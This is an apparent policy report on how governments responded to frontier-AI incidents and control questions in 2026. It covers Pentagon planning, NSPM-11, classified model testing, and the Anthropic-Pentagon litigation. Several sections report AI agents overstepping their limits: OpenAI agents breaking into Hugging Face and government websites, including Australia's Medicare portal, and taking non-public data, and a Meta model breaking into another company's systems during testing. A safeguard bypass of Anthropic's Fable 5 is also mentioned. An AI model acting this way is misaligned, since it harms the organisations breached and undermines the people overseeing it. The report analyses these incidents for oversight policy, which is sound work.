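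*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For the second kind, Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest early in limiting what an AI could attack. He also helped write the Intelligence Rising study and reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. So few people work on this subject that their papers are not fully independent, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence.

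### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

The U.S. defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the secretary of defence to set up, by 1 April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for future AI. A bill that Mike Rounds introduced in the Senate in July 2025 had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

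The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Its other members include:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget
- the department's chief digital and AI officer.

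The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defence innovation centres. The act reserves no seat for CAISI, the civilian testing centre, or for anyone whose job is to inspect the department from outside.

The committee must meet at least every three months. It has to forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, including in rival countries, and write a policy for evaluating and adopting systems more advanced than any that exist. It must also work out how commanders could override such systems, and how to defend against an adversary's AI. The act does not specifically require a plan for a commercial model that has escaped from its developer. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends that December. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report but can add a classified annex.

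In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked the department to brief his staff on its plans for the committee. In his letter, he suggested studying how to detect secret Chinese data centres and how China might sabotage American AI development (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The department does not appear to have said publicly whether it met the April deadline.

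In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed going much further. His amendment, printed as U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the department. Staff would run classified and unclassified war games, write response plans covering AI developers and the owners of large computing centres, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. They would also consider the rules for restricted data, the "born secret" category from 1946, as a model for keeping dangerous AI from spreading, and assess whether the department should lead a secret AGI project of its own. The same official would be responsible for preparing for an AI emergency and possibly for building the AI. The amendment is only a proposal and is far from becoming law.

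### The Hugging Face break-in

The first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In RAND's exercise, the government knew of the attack at once and had to find out who was responsible. This time, OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

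*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure. No public account says that an American agency had detected the break-in or traced it to OpenAI. The White House does not appear to have published its own findings.

It also had no clear general power to make a company switch off a dangerous model. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order AI companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that test. An order would also have come too late, because the agents' attack had ended a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. For a shutdown power to work, companies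 must also have a duty to report incidents quickly. Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was still considering such a duty.

### The White House talks in August

On 4 August White House officials met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. The same week Meta became the third major AI company to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

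The review followed President Trump's June order and was voluntary. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objected that only the companies taking part would know the rules.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the rules were still secret on 10 September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review or even disclose that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its newest model, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI because it relies on companies to lend it models.

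Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives arguments for and against secrecy. Nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret standards, and secrecy does little for public confidence. But the companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, so officials may simply want an early look at what new models can do. What they learn could help with both attack and defence, and would be worth keeping private.

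This is a good reason to hide the results of a hacking test, but a weaker one to hide which models the government reviews or what happens when a model does badly. The White House could have published its rules and kept the tests secret, as NIST did with TrojAI.

### The Australian Medicare portal

At the time of the August meeting, the Australian government did not know about another break-in that had happened in June. An internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* includes emails and text messages that show who knew what.

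| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency running Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
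| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute are aware of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in |

The public waited 97 days to learn of the break-in. The government was responsible for only the last 14 days, unless it should have noticed the break-in itself, which Albanese asked investigators to consider. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

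The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The number of sites the agents had reached was harder to establish. Albanese at first named three other sites, and Marles said the agents had used those normally and seen only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state government websites. By then the company had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The Australian government could examine its own computers, but it relied on OpenAI for the company's records of what the agents had done.

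Australia had no special rule requiring an AI company to report such an incident. The government set up a task force to review its procedures and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. It also considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Parliament could question the company in public, although Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Somani and colleagues had asked governments to consider it more than a year earlier.

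On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages about the break-in. In them, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. No comparable records have become public about the White House's handling of the Hugging Face case. The Australian government now wants to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

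## A restricted model inside the security agencies: Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA in 2026

Companies were running the models that escaped in the break-ins of 2026. The NSA's use of Mythos is the closest real case of a security agency running a model that its maker had held back as too dangerous to release. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk five weeks before the company announced Mythos.

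### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The best record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied national security customers with a special version, Claude Gov, under looser rules than it set for the public. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. They were still barred from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but only by the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

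The department did not at first treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a department-wide AI platform, officials told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to include similar wording in every AI contract.

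Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up all but the last two restrictions, which he kept mainly on practical grounds. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also said that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI made possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

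Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

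Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for departments that depended on them. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

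Other agencies obeyed the president within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic the year before to build a classifier for nuclear conversations, issued stop-work orders to the company. A dispute about weapons and surveillance could therefore interrupt safety work.

### The case against Claude

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. He described Claude as a "black box" that was under a hostile party's control and that Anthropic might disable or alter during a war.

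Evidence in the lawsuits discredited this claim. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it for the department's systems. An update means training a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

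The department also pointed to three incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix this. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to either ban.

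If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the department had some reason to complain that Anthropic had a veto, because commanders can't plan around a supplier that might not answer when they call. But that was a reason to reject the contract, and Anthropic had already offered to leave.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March, one in the federal district court in northern California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

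| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Lin blocks the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation, but speed up the case |
| 27 August | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and makes her block permanent |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

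In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation. They thought having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war would be worse than a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts reached different results partly because of the word "adversary". The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the same sort of risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Two of the three judges in Washington concluded that the supplier's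 intentions did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought the 2018 act also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges relied instead on the company's control over training and on updates it could in theory send. But every supplier trains its own models, so the same reasoning would let the department exclude any AI company whose product it found unpredictable, and that probably covers all of them.

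The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted, although they had largely the same record. Lin decided that Hegseth and the president were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Michael's memorandum had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

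The timing partly supports the appeals court, because Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's statement. But Michael and Amodei had already raised the press coverage in their emails, and a department worried only about a contract term would have had little reason to complain about publicity in a risk assessment. Both the contract term and the publicity probably motivated the department. Lin's legal test required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, and it did not persuade her.

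The department also skipped steps that the 2018 act requires before an exclusion takes effect. The D.C. Circuit called this a harmless error. Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, called the whole process a "sham" in a brief of 20 October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced the result before looking for reasons.

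On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

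Anthropic has so far won under one law and lost under the other. The Pentagon can exclude the company from its contracts, but Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence, remains blocked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding.

Anthropic was at least able to read the case against it, unlike the editors of *The Progressive* in 1979. The lawsuits revealed Michael's memorandum and months of private emails. No comparable record exists for the NSA's use of Mythos, which has not been the subject of a lawsuit.

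### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In a statement published by the institute, he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

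The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied any interest in the two uses that Anthropic wanted to ban, mass surveillance of Americans and the use of weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the bans would have had little effect on the military's operations. But an official could reasonably object to letting a supplier set limits, since one that wins a first limit may ask for another.

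Anthropic agreed that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. But it argued that a manufacturer may say what its product isn't fit to do, and that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. The executive also interprets the law for itself, often in secret. The NSA ran STELLARWIND for more than two years on the basis of a legal opinion that the agency's own lawyers were not allowed to read.

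Both sides have a point about democracy, but neither a defence secretary nor a company should decide how far the state may watch its citizens. Congress could forbid particular uses, whoever the supplier is. As Lin acknowledged, the department was always free to buy from another company, so the court case was about how severely it could punish a company for refusing.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, and accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. It said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. In the contract extracts it published, the limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems running, and involve employees with security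 clearances. After criticism, it amended the agreement within days to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a further agreement.

In a leaked note to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the department as a customer. The two companies' terms did differ in an important way, though. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold even if the law changed, while OpenAI's limit on weapons depended partly on a policy the department could rewrite. But OpenAI kept technical safeguards that Anthropic had given up for Claude Gov, where monitoring could neither block requests nor report them to Anthropic.

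### Mythos reaches the NSA

On 7 April Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start on attackers, and it did not release Mythos to the public. In tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

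By then the company had briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and reporters learned that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur, and the government gave her no evidence to explain the contradiction.

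In June the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence. Small Wars Journal's short note on the story, *Financial Times* (2026), adds that nobody had confirmed whether the agency used the model to attack foreign networks. Engineers on site could see problems that a distant supplier would miss, but they would be bound by secrecy and could not freely warn the public or perhaps even their own managers.

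The legal basis for the NSA's use is unclear. The order to remove Anthropic's products gave the department 180 days, but phasing out a supplier would not normally involve starting to use its new model. Lin's ruling of 26 March had lifted the president's ban and one of the two designations, but left the other in force. Anthropic told the court that it had done some work on securing critical software for national security customers at no cost to them, and a procurement law may not cover free work. Any of these might explain the arrangement, but officials have not said which does.

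Few of the claims about Mythos in government come from a named person who was in a position to know.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic briefed agencies and gave government partners access | Anthropic's evidence in the California case, which the government did not contradict |
| The NSA was using Mythos in April | Two unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Axios |
| About six Anthropic engineers worked at the NSA | Unnamed sources who spoke to the *Financial Times* |
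| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems within hours | Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director |
| Mythos found certain flaws in classified systems within hours | One unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press |
| The NSA used Mythos to attack foreign networks | Unconfirmed |

The unnamed sources may well be right, since several reports agree that the NSA had the model. But an official who leaks may want to show that the agency is keeping up with AI, or to embarrass the Pentagon for blacklisting a company it needs.

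### The test on classified systems

On 11 June, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that Mythos had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

The official who spoke to the Associated Press twelve days later claimed only that Mythos had found "certain vulnerabilities". The official added that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

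The two accounts differ on how far Mythos got and how many systems it affected. Finding a flaw can mean spotting a mistake in a program's code. To break in, an attacker must turn that mistake into a working attack, get past other defences and reach something valuable, which many flaws never make possible. "Almost all" describes a proportion, while "certain vulnerabilities" could mean three flaws in one network or hundreds across dozens of networks.

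Both men might be describing the same test accurately. Mythos could have found the first flaws within hours and used them to break in over the following days, with that distinction lost as the story passed from Rudd to Warner. Or the official might have been playing down an embarrassing result. Warner is a named source and sits on the committee that oversees the NSA, but he was repeating something he had heard. The unnamed official may have had more direct knowledge, but outsiders cannot judge that.

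Even an accurate score would need context. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the testers must have given Mythos a way in or a copy of the software to examine. A foreign hacker would first have to gain that access. It would also help to know how human experts had done on the same networks with the same access. If the experts had also broken into most of the networks, the result would be stronger evidence that the networks were weak than that the model was extraordinary.

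The uncertainty matters because Warner was using the test to argue for a law that would make government evaluation of frontier models compulsory before release. An unclassified summary could give the number of systems tested, the share Mythos entered and the access it started with, without revealing where the flaws were. Legislators could then debate the policy without first deciding whose account of the test to believe.

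### The June suspension

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The letter was the directive that led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. It covered even foreign nationals living in the United States, and the company could not reliably tell its users' nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

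The trouble had started when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, who feared that criminals could use the method for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things. One security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. A report from a single source gave another reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

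More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the directive, saying that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the suspension hindered defenders more than attackers, who could use something else. But losing the models for three weeks was a small loss if the specialists were wrong about what the Amazon method made possible. The directive was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger officials saw was the one the specialists denied.

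The letter relied on the government's power to control exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses. They treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is why the directive applied to a foreign engineer in California. Congress also exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic could make Hegseth's department defend its reasons in court, but it would have found it much harder to make the Commerce Department do so.

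Officials designed these export rules for things that cross a border, such as a machine, a file or a set of plans. With an AI service, the model weights stay in an American data centre and only questions and answers cross the border. It isn't clear whether the export is the weights, an answer, or the ability to get more answers. Hoefer mainly worries that the government settles such questions through individual letters. Each decision becomes a precedent, and companies may end up following rules that nobody proposed in public.

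When parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as well, DiMolfetta linked this to the White House's limits and the supply-chain dispute. At about the same time, The Next Web wrote that the NSA still had permission to use Mythos on classified networks. Perhaps some staff were using a copy on the agency's own computers, which Anthropic could not switch off, while others reached the newer model through Anthropic's servers. A nationality rule made little sense for NSA staff, who need security clearances and are almost all American citizens.

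The government eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. By 1 July he was lifting most of the remaining controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*), and Fable 5 returned to general sale.

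In return, Anthropic added classifiers that detect most attempts to use the Amazon method and pass the request to a weaker model, though it admitted that they would also catch some harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to models that might affect national security, and information about misuse, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. For three weeks, one model had in effect needed a licence from the commerce secretary, although the president's order of 2 June had said that no model would need one.

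### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June, a week before the suspension, Trump signed a directive meant to prevent companies from cutting off agencies' access to their AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems, and directs them to adopt the best commercial models "without delay".

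Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A company could still switch off a model in breach of its contract, so an agency that wanted to be certain would have to run its own copy, as the department already did with Claude Gov. This would protect soldiers from losing a system in battle, but it would also create more copies of the weights for spies to steal.

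The rule could also delay fixes to safety problems. If a company discovered that a model it had supplied had a hidden loyalty, or behaved dangerously in untested situations, it could warn the agency but could not withdraw or repair the model without permission. A company with engineers on site might persuade officials quickly. Otherwise, the decision would be left to people who need the system for their work and may have seen no sign of trouble.

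It is uncertain whether the rule also covers a ban like Anthropic's. A promise in a contract doesn't physically prevent anything, but a model trained to refuse certain orders might. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing intelligence on threats, and the NSA's work with Anthropic would fit either purpose. Agency heads must report each exception to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

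The memorandum requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". The definition does not specify whose objectives, although other passages require agencies to follow the law. A model that refused a plainly illegal order would be less steerable in this sense, but it would better protect against the kind of abuse that Forethought's researchers fear.

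Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This comes closest to preventing loss of control, but it does not require that people be able to stop the system or set a deadline for acting. The memorandum's definition of incident response is even narrower, covering worse performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were performing very well, so an official who followed the definition closely might not have counted such a break-in as an incident unless it also involved a malfunction or leaked data.

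Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level. Holding a named person responsible is better than blaming a machine, but it leaves the people giving the orders to judge whether those orders comply. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

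Biden's Memorandum 25 came with a list of forbidden uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. The new memorandum cancels Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which apparently includes that list, and orders a replacement policy within 90 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, says the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. An inspector can check whether an agency has followed a list of forbidden uses, whereas what counts as "unlawful" depends on whose legal opinion the agency follows.

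*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, is more favourable. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible, but doubts that this White House will respect the limits it has set itself. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the ban on companies disabling systems settles who controls a deployed model but not who decides what counts as lawful use. He wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law.

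The rule on autonomous weapons could change sooner, because the memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the department's directive on them. That directive sets out when people must exercise judgement over the use of force. OpenAI's limit on weapons refers to department policy, so a looser directive could have loosened that limit too, unless the contract tied it to the older version.

The president also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, "to address sensitive national security issues". Memorandum 25 had one as well, and some details, such as which foreign systems the agencies are studying, would be foolish to publish. But an annex can also contain exceptions, and readers of the public text cannot tell whether this one narrows the ban on unlawful surveillance, explains it or leaves it unchanged.

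## Classified testing of AI models and who can inspect it, June to December 2026

NSPM-11 covers the AI that security agencies use themselves. A separate order, which President Trump signed three days earlier, on 2 June, covers how the government tests the hacking ability of unreleased company models. Under that order, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous and the test is kept secret, but companies choose whether to take part.

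### How the order works

Three bodies had 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The text that the White House published sets out these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building might count as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well the model can hack.
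3. The NSA's director decides whether the result puts the model above a threshold. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he makes the decision.
4. If the model is above the threshold, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

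Agencies may therefore have a model well before the public does. The order does not ban covered models, and it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get them where appropriate, since a model that finds flaws is also useful to the people who repair them.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, and a still earlier one would have made the tests compulsory. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use their say over partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted one such company, Anthropic, three months earlier.

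The licensing clause states only that nothing in the order's section on testing authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It leaves powers under other laws untouched. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. After that, companies had reason to wonder how officials might use a bad result from a voluntary test.

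### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework for these voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The order makes the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, which many people outside government had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that officials were not going to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

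Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials showed companies the final text at the meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

People briefed at the meeting described some of the framework's contents for an earlier article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The order instead uses only a threshold for hacking ability. One person familiar with the discussions said that, in effect, officials expected companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. A developer that is unsure whether its model is covered can ask, but cannot work this out beforehand.

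During a review, the government must keep the model in high-security storage and log everyone who uses it. The framework also limits use by "employees". Fortune took this to mean the company's own staff, which would stop a company from running an unreleased model internally while officials examined it. The word might instead refer to government employees, in which case the limit would mainly protect the company against theft and leaks.

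Officials asked for models as close as possible to public release, so testers examine roughly what customers will get, but only late in development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before such a review would normally have begun. The final text also contained no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies that provide the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

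It is hard to tell how much of the scheme is operating. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that he did not name any company or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on a government network or testing a model for dangers. Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI had submitted Astra is better evidence that reviews take place, though it doesn't show what the reviewers did.

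### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers cannot control who uses them after release, and states that nothing in it restricts these models once they are released.

One reason is that a voluntary scheme depends on cooperation, which the American government can't expect from Chinese laboratories. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. The NSA also doesn't need a Chinese company's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

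This reasoning does not apply to American developers of open-weight models, who could lend their models to the government before release. An early test would arguably matter more for these models, because nobody can recall the copies if officials find a danger after release. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

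According to Fortune, some smaller companies also fear that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others think the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer hurdles.

### CAISI stops publishing its evaluations

Before the June order, CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian centre, was the main American office for testing commercial models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with other developers to fit the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that some of CAISI's evaluations covered advanced, still-unreleased models.

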